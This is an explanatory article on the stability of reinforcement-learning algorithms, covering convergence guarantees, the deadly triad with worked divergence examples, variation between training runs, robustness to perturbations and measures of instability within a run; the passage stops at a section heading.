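# Stability of reinforcement-learning algorithms: convergence, variation between training runs, and robustness to perturbations

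## What it means for a learning algorithm to be stable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers who call a reinforcement-learning algorithm stable may mean that its learning converges, that repeating the training gives the same result, or that the trained program still performs well when conditions change. An algorithm can have one of these properties without the others.

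### The vocabulary, on one small robot

As an example, a two-legged robot must cross a room to a mark on the floor without falling. The program that controls the robot is the agent, and the room and the robot's body make up the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's joint angles, speeds and position and how slippery the floor is. The agent receives an observation, here the readings of the robot's sensors, which may be noisy or incomplete. It picks an action (a torque for each joint), the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. In this example the reward is 100 for reaching the mark, −100 for falling and 0 otherwise. Each attempt is an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the mark, when it falls, or after 1,000 time steps.

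The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, reaching the mark on step 50 is worth 100 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61, and reaching it on step 100 is worth about 37. Discounting therefore favours reaching the mark sooner. It also means that a late fall lowers the return less than an early one.

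A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from then on. The value is nearly 100 when a robot is upright and one step from the mark, and nearly −100 when it has tipped too far to recover. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and many algorithms learn by reducing the difference between its two sides. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

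Algorithms differ in which of these objects they learn. Value-based methods learn action values and choose the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic) that evaluates its actions.

Three standard examples are DQN, SAC and PPO. DQN, the deep Q-network, is value-based and became known for playing Atari games from screen images. SAC, soft actor-critic, suits continuous actions such as torques. PPO, proximal policy optimization, follows the policy gradient but clips its objective so that an update gains nothing by moving the policy far from the previous one. PPO normally trains a value function too, so *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists it as an actor-critic method. These families overlap,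 and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places actor-critic methods inside the policy-based family.

### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A training run is one complete execution of the learning algorithm from a fresh start. Each run involves randomness in the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries, and events in the environment. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Runs are identically configured if they differ only in seed. A learning curve plots the score (the return averaged over episodes) against the amount of training. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training.

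Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a single run in a small maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.99. The agent happened to reach the goal early, in under 200 steps, but the next episode took so long that its return was effectively zero. By the end, the agent reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for returns of about 0.84 to 0.86, near the best possible. To see whether that agent was simply lucky, they ran 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same maze, and the best and the worst performed very differently.

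Differences between training runs have been traced to the agent's random starting point and the data it encounters. The data matters more in reinforcement learning than in most machine learning because the agent produces its own training data. A robot that by luck takes three good steps on its first day collects data about walking, so it has more to learn from the next day than a robot that fell at once and collected data about falling.

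### Settling, repeatability and robustness

A single run settles, or converges, if its learned values, parameters or policy approach a limit. Mathematicians can prove convergence for some algorithms under restrictive conditions. Outside those conditions, researchers mostly look at learning curves. A plateau in the curve suggests convergence but doesn't prove it, because the parameters can keep changing while the score stays the same.

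Repeatability is whether the robot's makers would get the same result each time if they trained it ten times and changed only the random seed.

Robustness is the degree to which a finished policy keeps its performance, or stays within its safety limits, under every change in a stated perturbation set. A claim of robustness is vague unless it specifies this set. For the robot, the set might contain all pushes below a certain force, all sensor errors up to two degrees, or all floors with at least half the usual friction.

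*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) similarly separates variation within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. The last is narrower than robustness because it repeats a test under the same conditions, and the robot might reliably cross a bare floor but still fall on a rug.

Four cases show how far these properties come apart.

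A training run can converge to a bad policy. When a robot is learning to walk, almost every early attempt ends in a fall and a penalty of 100, so the agent learns to crouch in place until time runs out, for a return of 0. Its learning curve then flattens, other seeds may well find the same crouch, and a moderate push does not change the score. Such an algorithm converges, gives similar results between runs and is robust to perturbations, but the robot has not learned to walk. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that common actor-critic algorithms use biased updates, which in some known cases diverge and in others converge to suboptimal solutions.

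Training runs can each progress smoothly but end with very different results. Suppose a robot is trained with ten different random seeds. With five of them it learns to walk, and with the other five it learns to shuffle and reaches its destination half as often. All ten learning curves rise steadily and level off, so looking at any one of them would not reveal a problem.

An algorithm can repeatably yield a fragile policy. For example, every seed might produce a robot that walks well but falls when the floor changes. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate only the fragility, using the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. SAC learned to make it run after about 200,000 steps, and the score then plateaued. They froze the policy, put it to use, and after a further 200,000 steps halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance dropped sharply. The gait was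 still the right one, but the torques no longer produced it. When they instead had the policy choose joint angles and added a simple low-level controller that adjusted to the new friction, the robot ran well again.

An erratic training run can still produce a robust policy. For example, the score might swing throughout the run and never settle, but the developers save a checkpoint every hour, and the one from hour 31 walks on every floor in the perturbation set. Once they freeze that policy, the swings before and after it don't harm its performance. The swings do cost money, however. Chan and colleagues point out that users of an unstable algorithm need to save and test checkpoints more often to catch the peak. The chosen checkpoint also needs a fresh set of test episodes, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

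### Two other meanings of stability

The same word has settled meanings in two neighbouring fields, and results about one kind of stability do not carry over to another.

In learning theory, algorithmic stability is about how much the output of an algorithm depends on any single training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, give the standard definitions. Let A_S be the function that an algorithm learns from a set S of m examples, and let S∖i be the same set without example i. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

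|loss(A_S, z) − loss(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every removed example i and every test example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Their purpose is to bound the gap between the error on the training set and the error on new data. (An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function has β = 0, so here too stability is no guarantee of quality.)

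Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability in terms of changes to the data and consider only deterministic algorithms, whereas a test of repeatability keeps the configuration fixed and changes the seed. Their theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The walking robot's data violates that assumption, because what the robot learns from one stumble affects what it does next, and therefore what it records. Deleting that stumble from its history would also change all the data that came later.

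In control theory, stability is a property of the controlled machine. A robot's upright posture is an equilibrium if the robot would stay upright when nothing disturbed it. The equilibrium is stable in Aleksandr Lyapunov's sense if a robot that starts close to upright stays close to upright, and asymptotically stable if the robot also returns to upright. Engineers usually prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. A machine can be stable in this sense with a hand-designed controller that involves no learning.

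Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, warn against confusing the two uses and reserve the word "convergence" for the learning process. Learning can succeed without making the machine stable. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no discounting, the optimal policy is guaranteed to stabilize the system, because the expected future cost is a Lyapunov function. Buşoniu and colleagues report that, with discounting, the optimal policy may leave the system unstable unless γ is close enough to 1. For example, if the robot's reward also penalized effort and γ were low, the optimal policy could be to save effort now and let the robot tip over slowly, because the fall would come late and be heavily discounted.

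### Spread and bad outcomes in ten scores

Repeatability needs numbers. Suppose ten identically configured runs of the robot's training end with these scores, without discounting:

−8, 62, 70, 70, 78, 80, 84, 84, 88, 92

The mean is 70. The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which here is 84 − 70 = 14.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst X% of outcomes, and X must be reported with it. For the worst 20% of this list, CVaR is the average of −8 and 62, which is 27. For the worst 10%, it is −8.

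The two measures can change independently. If the −8 were −98, the score of a robot that almost always falls, the IQR would still be 14, but the CVaR for the worst 20% would drop from 27 to −18. Chan and colleagues therefore use both, and apply them within runs, across runs and across episodes of a fixed policy. They prefer the IQR to the standard deviation because the distribution of training scores is often far from bell-shaped, with one cluster near the starting level and another near the final level.

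They also warn that a confidence interval measures uncertainty about a summary such as the mean, not the spread between runs. That uncertainty shrinks as runs accumulate. The standard error of the mean in the list above is about 9. With a thousand runs of the same kind it would be about 0.9, but the IQR would still be about 14, because more runs improve the estimate of how much the robots differ without reducing the differences.

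### Why the distinctions matter for safety

A sudden drop in performance during training wastes some computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can cause repeated falls, perhaps near people. Chan and colleagues describe unpredictable performance during learning as potentially dangerous. The usual objective does little to prevent it, because it covers the return of the policy and not how the agent behaves while learning a good one. Designers can add penalties for unsafe actions, but Vernade and colleagues point out that the agent may still violate the safety limits while it learns.

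Systems are also retrained. Suppose the robot's makers test one policy for a month, approve it, and then train again because they have fitted a new sensor. The new policy's score is a fresh draw from something like the list of ten scores. Nine of those ten policies are tolerable, but with the tenth the robot falls more often than it reaches its destination. A month of good results from the earlier policy can't show whether the new one will be that bad.

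Averages also hide rare failures within a single policy. A robot that reaches the mark in 990 of 1,000 episodes and falls in the other 10 has a score of 98. If those 10 episodes were the only ones on wet tiles, the robot fell every time the tiles were wet.

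## When learning is guaranteed to converge

Researchers have proved that several reinforcement-learning algorithms converge, but each proof depends on how the agent stores its values and where its data comes from. The guarantees are strongest for small problems in which every state has its own stored value, and weakest for large neural networks.

### Repeated updates in a table

Suppose an environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent keeps a table V with one value per state. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions:

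V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration solves this equation by repetition. The agent fills the table with guesses, computes the right-hand side for every state, writes the results back into the table, and starts again. One pass over all the states is a sweep.

This works because the sweep is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables closer together by at least a fixed factor. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces that to γd. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen the gap, because the maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them. After one sweep, the tables therefore differ by at most γd.

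A sweep leaves the true solution unchanged, so if one of the tables is the true solution, the largest error in the other shrinks by at least the factor γ per sweep. After k sweeps, it is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 sweeps. With γ = 0.99, this takes 459 sweeps, because rewards far in the future count for more and information about them moves back through the table slowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares these counts with those for policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current policy and then switches to the best action in every state. Policy iteration typically finishes in 5 to 10 rounds for either value of γ, but each round requires solving a system of linear equations.

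No randomness enters either method, and the starting guesses don't affect the limit. Two runs always end with the same values.

### Learning from samples

Usually the agent doesn't know the probabilities and sees only one next state at a time. Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, replaces the average over next states with the single one that occurred:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

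The number in brackets is the temporal-difference error, and α is the step size. On average the update still moves the table towards the solution, but each update is noisy. The theory of such updates is called stochastic approximation, and Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro began it in 1951.

Q-learning in a table converges to the correct action values with probability one if the states and actions are finite in number, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state and action satisfy

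Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

An infinite sum of step sizes ensures that the agent can correct any initial error. Without noise, an update with step size α towards a fixed target removes a fraction α of the remaining error. If the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the error never falls below half its initial value.

The noise dies out because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. If α instead stays at 0.1 while an agent estimates an average reward from samples with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true average with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and make the estimate the plain average of all samples so far.

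Learning from samples is much slower than exact computation. Rawat ran Q-learning with ten seeds on a two-state problem about when to replace an engine, with γ = 0.9. The largest error, averaged over the seeds, fell from 4.81 after the first sweep to 0.031 after 40,000. Exact value iteration is guaranteed to shrink an error by the same factor in 48 sweeps.

### Replacing the noisy updates with a smooth curve

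A more general way to prove convergence is the ordinary-differential-equation method. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, write the algorithm as

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ H(xₙ, Yₙ₊₁)

where x holds the learned numbers, Y is the random data and H is the update. Let h(x) be the average of H over the data. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and x increasingly follows the smooth curve given by dx/dt = h(x). If every such curve leads to the same point, x converges to that point as well.

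The argument only works if x stays bounded, which is often the hard part to prove. (Liu and colleagues call this boundedness "stability", a narrower meaning than any of the three at issue here.) Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn gave a test for it in 2000. Their test looks at the average update from very far away, by computing

h∞(x) = limit of h(cx)/c as c grows

If every solution of dx/dt = h∞(x) returns to zero, then x stays bounded with probability one. For example, if h(x) = 5 − 2x, then h(cx)/c = 5/c − 2x, which approaches h∞(x) = −2x as c grows. When x is far from zero, the 5, which might come from a reward, is negligible, and the −2x term moves x back toward zero. If instead h(x) = 5 + 2x, the update moves a distant x even farther from zero, and the condition fails.

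Borkar and Meyn's theorem assumes that the noise in each update is independent of the past. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this kind of assumption holds for tabular Q-learning and very few other cases. Data from a walking robot violates it, because the robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago. Liu and colleagues extended the theorem to such data. An earlier extension required the update to pull inward for every possible piece of data, but theirs requires this only on average, a condition that many more algorithms satisfy.

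### Temporal-difference learning with linear approximation

Tables quickly become too large, since Go alone has about 10¹⁷⁰ states. An agent can instead describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as a robot's speed and the tilt of its torso, and estimate the value as a weighted sum V(s) = w·φ(s). Temporal-difference learning then updates the weights after each step:

w ← w + α [ r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s) ] φ(s)

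Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this converges. Their result has these premises:

- The policy stays fixed. The agent estimates how good one policy is and doesn't try to improve it.
- The policy can get from any state to any other, and doesn't return to states on a rigid cycle. Each state then has a long-run frequency. A pit that the robot can fall into but never leave would break this premise.
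- The estimate is linear in the weights, and the features don't change during learning. None of them is a combination of the others.
- The discount is below 1, and the step sizes satisfy the two conditions on their sums.
- The agent updates states in the order in which the policy visits them, so that each state counts as often as it really occurs.

Under these assumptions, the weights converge with probability one to a single limit. This limit is usually not the exact value function, which the chosen features may be unable to represent. Its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error achievable with any weights, when both errors are averaged using the long-run frequencies. That factor is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so even a convergent method may give poor estimates when the features are poor.

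A variant called TD(λ) reduces the factor to (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) by blending in rewards from further ahead. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 10.9 when λ = 0.9 and exactly 1 when λ = 1. Blending in these rewards also makes each update noisier.

The proof relies most on the last premise. A Bellman update typically produces a function that no choice of weights can reproduce, so the algorithm in effect moves to the closest function it can represent, a step called projection. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy measure distance by weighting each state's squared error by how often the policy visits that state. Under this measure, the Bellman update shrinks distances by the factor γ and the projection never increases them, so the combination is again a contraction. If states appear in the data with other frequencies, the projection uses a different measure of distance and may increase the distances that the Bellman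 update shrank. With γ = 0.99, an increase of just over 1% is enough to cancel the shrinkage.

### A divergent example with one weight

Two states are enough to show this. The agent has a single weight w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, the episode ends after the second, and every reward is zero. Both true values are therefore zero, and w = 0 gives them exactly.

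Suppose the agent updates only the first state, again and again. The target is γ × 2w and the current estimate is w, so the temporal-difference error is (2γ − 1)w. The update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its initial size. The agent raises w to bring the first estimate closer to the second, but this raises the second estimate by twice as much, so the gap grows.

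A smaller step size only slows the growth. With α = 0.001, the same increase takes about 9,500 updates. Even if the step sizes shrink over time, w still grows without limit when they satisfy Σ αₜ = ∞, the condition that lets a convergent algorithm correct any initial error.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. It consists of function approximation, where changing the estimate for one state also changes others; bootstrapping, where the agent uses its own estimates as learning targets; and off-policy learning, where the data doesn't come from the policy being evaluated. Updating only the first state is off-policy because any policy that enters the second state must also leave it.

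Removing any one of the three makes the example harmless:

| Change to the example | Effect with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| None | Each update multiplies w by 1.098 |
| A separate table entry for each state | The first entry approaches 0.99 times the second, which stays where it is |
| The actual return (zero) as the target | Each update multiplies w by 0.9 |
| Updates to both states in every episode | Each episode multiplies w by 0.66 |

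Murphy says these divergences occur because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize a fixed objective. In ordinary regression the targets are fixed, so each small step reduces the same error on average. Here the target is 1.98w, which changes whenever w does.

Leemon Baird gave a well-known larger example in 1995. It has six states arranged in a star, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.99. States 1 to 5 lead to state 6, which leads back to itself. Each state has its own weight, and all six share another weight, w₀. The value estimate is w₀ + 2wₛ for each state s from 1 to 5, and 2w₀ + w₆ for state 6. If w₆ starts at 10 and all the other weights start at 1, the first five estimates start at 3 and the sixth starts at 12.

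Each of the first five states has a target of 11.88 and an error of 8.88. If the agent updates all six states equally often, those five together raise w₀ by 44.4α, while state 6, with an error of only −0.12, lowers it by 0.24α. Repeated updates widen this imbalance, and the weights grow without bound. An agent that followed the policy would spend nearly all its time in state 6, where the small downward corrections would eventually outweigh the increases. Rawat stresses that this isn't overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data, because more data doesn't help. The features can also represent the correct answer exactly, so the problem isn't a lack of better features.

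Practitioners accept the risk of divergence because all three parts of the triad are useful. Large problems need approximation, and bootstrapping lets the agent learn before an episode ends. Off-policy learning lets it reuse old experience and explore with one policy while learning about another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that DQN combines all three, since it uses a neural network, learns from its own one-step predictions, and trains on stored data from earlier policies. Yet DQN often works well. The triad makes divergence possible, but whether it happens depends on the features and the data. In lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna tentatively suggests that off-policy learning may be fine when the policy used to explore is close to the one being learned about, since the two then visit similar states.

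### Remedies and their assumptions

Baird's remedy was to follow the true gradient of the squared Bellman error, which is a fixed objective. To estimate that gradient without bias, the agent needs two independent next states from the same starting state. A simulator can provide them, but a robot that has just slipped can't return to exactly the same state to sample a second outcome. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) adds that Baird's method often learns slowly in practice. Another early alternative, least-squares temporal-difference learning, handles off-policy data better, but its computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights, so it can't be used for large networks.

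**Gradient temporal-difference methods** do not need two next states. They minimize the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent, and learn a second set of weights to estimate the gradient. In the example with w and 2w, the objective is (0.98w)², so an exact gradient step with α = 0.1 multiplies w by about 0.904 instead of 1.098. The convergence proof covers linear approximation. The second set doubles the number of weights to learn and adds a second step size to tune.

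Target networks keep the same objective but temporarily fix the targets. DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only occasionally. Between refreshes, learning is ordinary regression towards fixed targets.

This alone doesn't make the two-state example converge. If the old copy has weight w⁻, the regression takes w to 1.98w⁻. The next refresh copies that value into w⁻, so w nearly doubles with every refresh. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) gives convergence results for linear approximation. According to Rawat, the limit is a regularized solution, meaning one shifted by a penalty on large weights. Rawat also reports a 2023 result by Fellows and colleagues that extends to nonlinear networks if the refreshes are far enough apart. The two-state example must fall outside that result's conditions, because waiting longer between refreshes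 only brings the growth per refresh closer to 1.98.

The penalty can also work without a target network. Rawat describes a 2024 version by Lim and Lee that subtracts a multiple η of the weights in each update. In the two-state example, the factor per update becomes 1 + α(2γ − 1 − η), so w shrinks once η exceeds 0.98. But the penalty also distorts the answer. With η = 1, an isolated estimate that should be 10 settles at 5. This does no harm in the two-state example only because the correct weight is zero.

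For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so the resulting feature vector always has the same length (leaving aside any learned scale factors). The two-state example diverges because the second state's feature is twice as long as the first's. If both had length 1, the two estimates would be equal, and each update would multiply w by 1 + α(γ − 1), or 0.999. The agent could then no longer tell the states apart from that single feature, but when there are many features it can still do so from the direction of the vector.

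If all feature vectors have the same length, no single repeated transition can cause divergence when the step size is small, but a mixture of transitions still might. Adding a small penalty prevents this. Suppose each feature vector has length 1, and let p and q be the components of φ(s) and φ(s′) along any unit vector in the space of weights. The average outward push from a transition is γpq − p², which is at most γ²/4. A penalty η above γ²/4, about 0.245 for γ = 0.99, therefore guarantees convergence for any mixture of data, under the usual conditions on step sizes and noise. This calculation assumes fixed features, but in a deep network the earlier layers keep changing them. The calculation therefore explains why normalisation helps but doesn't prove that a whole network converges.

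In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated a deep network's update by a linear one and worked out when it is a contraction. They used this analysis to build an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robots without target networks and matched or beat most methods of the time. These results support their explanation of divergence, but an approximation that holds for small updates doesn't guarantee that a whole training run will converge.

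### What policy-gradient theory guarantees

Policy-gradient methods have a fixed objective, the expected return. If the objective is smooth, the gradient estimates are right on average, and the steps are suitably small, standard theory shows that the gradient approaches zero. A point where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, may be the best policy, but it may also be only a local optimum or a saddle point, where the return rises in some directions and falls in others.

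Stronger guarantees exist in special cases. Gradient ascent reaches the best policy if the policy is tabular (it has a separate adjustable preference for every action in every state), the gradients are exact, and the starting states cover the whole environment. Global convergence can also be proved for linear systems with quadratic costs. For neural-network policies in general, gradient ascent is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point. Rawat lists the lack of global guarantees outside the tabular case among the main practical weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

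A small gradient doesn't mean that the agent is near the best policy, even when that policy is the only optimum. Suppose a robot chooses between crouching, for a return of 0, and walking, for a return of 100. It walks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the parameter it learns. The expected return is 100p, and its gradient is 100p(1 − p). At p = 0.000001, the robot almost never walks, yet the gradient is only about 0.0001. The gradient is the same at p = 0.999999, where the robot almost always walks, so a theorem that only bounds the gradient doesn't rule out either case.

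In actor-critic methods, the critic's errors also bias the gradient, which makes convergence harder to prove. Many proofs assume that the critic gets many updates for each change to the actor, or that the actor's steps become vanishingly small compared with the critic's, but practitioners rarely meet either condition.

### Recent theory for deep networks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) analysed an algorithm closer to practice in *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*. The algorithm updates the actor and critic together, with step sizes in a fixed ratio, and allows continuous states and actions. It maximises the long-run average reward per time step rather than a discounted return. At each time step, the agent updates its estimate of that average, then the critic, then the policy.

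An earlier result for multi-layer networks covered only finite sets of states and actions, and left an error that shrank with the width of the network but not with further training. Chen and colleagues removed that term. After T steps, the average squared gradient over the run is at most of order

log²T / √T + ε

where ε reflects how badly the best possible critic misjudges the values. Leaving aside the logarithm and ε, a run 100 times as long cuts the average squared gradient by a factor of 10, and so the size of the gradient by about 3. The bound is on an average over the run and not on the final policy. It also contains unspecified constants, so a developer couldn't use it to calculate how long to train a particular robot.

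The proof has seven assumptions. Two concern the critic's network, which must have bounded inputs, random initial weights and a smooth activation function. The smoothness requirement excludes the common ReLU function, whose slope jumps at zero. The best critic must change smoothly as the policy changes, and every policy must explore all parts of the state space. Under every policy that the actor might try, the system must also quickly approach its long-run behaviour from any starting state. This last assumption may not hold for a robot that can break a leg and never walk again.

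Another assumption is that moving the critic's weights away from the best ones always changes its output by a proportional amount. This can't hold for all weights, because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. It is more plausible near the initial weights, and the algorithm keeps the critic there. If an update takes the weights outside a ball of fixed radius around their initial values, the algorithm moves them back into it. Chen and colleagues justify the ball by requiring a very wide network, for which good solutions typically lie near the initial weights. Standard implementations of SAC and PPO don't constrain the weights this way.

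The last assumption limits how quickly the policy's log-probabilities can change with its parameters. A truncated Gaussian satisfies it, but an ordinary Gaussian doesn't, because an extreme action can make the rate of change arbitrarily large. The paper describes the policy in its pendulum experiment as Gaussian.

In that experiment, the average squared gradient fell roughly as T^(−0.51) over five runs, close to the predicted T^(−0.5), which supports the predicted rate on one simple task. On six simulated robots, a neural critic scored much better than a linear one, but bigger networks weren't always better. On the Half-Cheetah, the linear critic averaged 299, a network 256 units wide averaged 2,250, and one 512 units wide averaged only 1,692, a drop that can't be predicted from the theorem.

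The algorithm also learns from each transition only once, in the order they occur. SAC stores old transitions and reuses them, which brings back the off-policy part of the triad, and PPO passes over each batch several times. The proof therefore shows that a deep actor-critic method can converge without a table or linear features, but not that the commonly used versions do.

### Converging to a safe policy

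A convergence theorem describes the end result of learning and puts few limits on how the agent behaves before then. The guarantee for Q-learning even assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which for a real robot includes every torque that would make it fall over.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm may also converge to a poor policy, as with the robot that learned to crouch. Rawat notes that this can happen without any diagnostic sign. Diverging value estimates, by contrast, tend to become noticeably large.

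A policy that is optimal for the stated reward may still be unsafe. Suppose a robot earns 100 for reaching a mark and −100 for falling, with γ = 0.99. A careful gait always reaches the mark on step 100, for a discounted return of 37.0. A fast gait reaches it on step 50 in 90% of episodes and falls on step 50 in the rest, for an expected return of 48.9. If these are the only two gaits, value iteration converges to the fast one, and the robot falls in 10% of episodes. The careful gait becomes optimal only if the designers raise the penalty for falling to more than about 295.

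## How to detect instability during a training run

Most deep reinforcement learning does not meet the conditions of the convergence theorems, so developers have to monitor each run. They test the policy at intervals, plot its score, and record quantities inside the networks that may show instability before the score does.

### The plateau test

Developers usually check for convergence by looking for a plateau in evaluation scores. They might stop training when the average of the last ten evaluations is within 1% of the average of the ten before. But scores can plateau before training has converged. A robot that has learned to stand but not to walk scores 0 for a long time, then happens to take a first step and starts to improve. Scores can also stay flat before a collapse, because a value-based agent behaves the same even if all its value estimates grow a thousandfold, as long as their order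 doesn't change.

More careful definitions of a plateau tend to work only in hindsight. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, count a run as converged roughly when its score is within one standard deviation of the best score still to come. They applied this to finished runs, which they had extended by half the planned length to make convergence more likely to appear, but a developer watching a live run doesn't know its future scores.

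A plateau is even less informative when several agents learn at once. Such training may approach a fixed point, repeat a cycle, or move chaotically within a bounded region (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026, *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players' strategies can circle indefinitely around equal chances of heads and tails while each player's average winnings stay near zero.

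The way developers draw the curve can also hide instability. Suppose ten successive evaluations of the walking robot give these scores:

10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 40, 80, 95, 94, 96

The score falls by 50 at the sixth evaluation. A moving average over five evaluations gives 50, 56, 66, 75, 79.8 and 81, so the smoothed curve rises throughout and doesn't show the fall.

Many published curves show the training return, which comes from the episodes the agent learns from. In those episodes the agent adds randomness to its actions to explore, so a robot that walks well may fall because of a random torque. An average over recent training episodes also mixes results from several successive policies. To measure one policy, the developer has to freeze it and run separate evaluation episodes, with the exploration noise off if the robot will operate without it.

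### Measuring drops within a run

Chan and colleagues define three measures of instability within a single run. All of them use the evaluation scores.

One measure of instability during a run is the interquartile range (IQR) of the changes in score within a sliding window. Using changes removes the upward trend, which would otherwise count as variation. For example, the steadily rising scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 have an IQR of 40, but the changes between them are all 20, so their IQR is 0. Chan and colleagues justify using changes by arguing that training curves behave roughly like accumulated random shocks. Their evidence is mixed, since their statistical test rejected a random-walk component in 72% of the raw Atari curves.

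For the ten scores above, the changes are

20, 20, 20, 20, −50, 40, 15, −1, 2

and their IQR over the whole run is 18. With a window of five changes, the IQR is 0 for the first window, even though that window contains the fall of 50, because the IQR ignores the extremes. It is 16 for the last window. This measure therefore detects persistent jitter and can miss a single crash.

Short-term risk is the CVaR of the changes. The two worst changes here are −50 and −1, for an average of −25.5.

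Long-term risk is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is the fall from the best score so far. The drawdowns in the example are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −50, −10, 0, −1, 0

and the two worst average −30. Drawdown also catches slow declines. If a robot's score slid from 90 to 50 in steps of 2, no single change would look alarming, but the drawdown would reach −40. Chan and colleagues divide their measures by the range of scores that the algorithm covers, so that a fall of 30 counts for more on a task scored out of 100 than on one scored out of 10,000.

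The result can depend on how often the developer evaluates. Testing the robot half as often might give 10, 50, 90, 80 and 94, and the fall of 50 would appear as a fall of 10. Chan and colleagues say that, if performance has no cycles, less frequent evaluation biases only the drawdown measure and makes the others noisier. For short-term risk, they divide each change by the time between evaluations. This correction works for steady trends but not for random jumps. If the jumps are independent, quadrupling the interval only doubles the typical change, so dividing by the longer interval halves the measured risk. It is safer to keep the evaluation schedule the same for all three measures.

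None of these measures separates a temporary dip from a collapse. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) count a collapse as starting when the score drops more than two standard deviations below its earlier level, if it then stays there for 100 steps. Under a rule like this, the robot's fall to 40 was not a collapse, because the score was back at 80 by the next evaluation.

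Large temporary falls in return are common on some tasks. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and used 500 starting states to estimate the return of each policy produced during training. Their degradation measure is 0 if the current policy is the best so far, and 1 if its return is at or below the run's average so far. In the ten-score example, it is 1 at the sixth evaluation and about 0.27 at the seventh. The median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar lander to 0.44 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

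### Signals inside the networks

Developers can also watch the learning process itself. Each of the usual signals points to a different failure.

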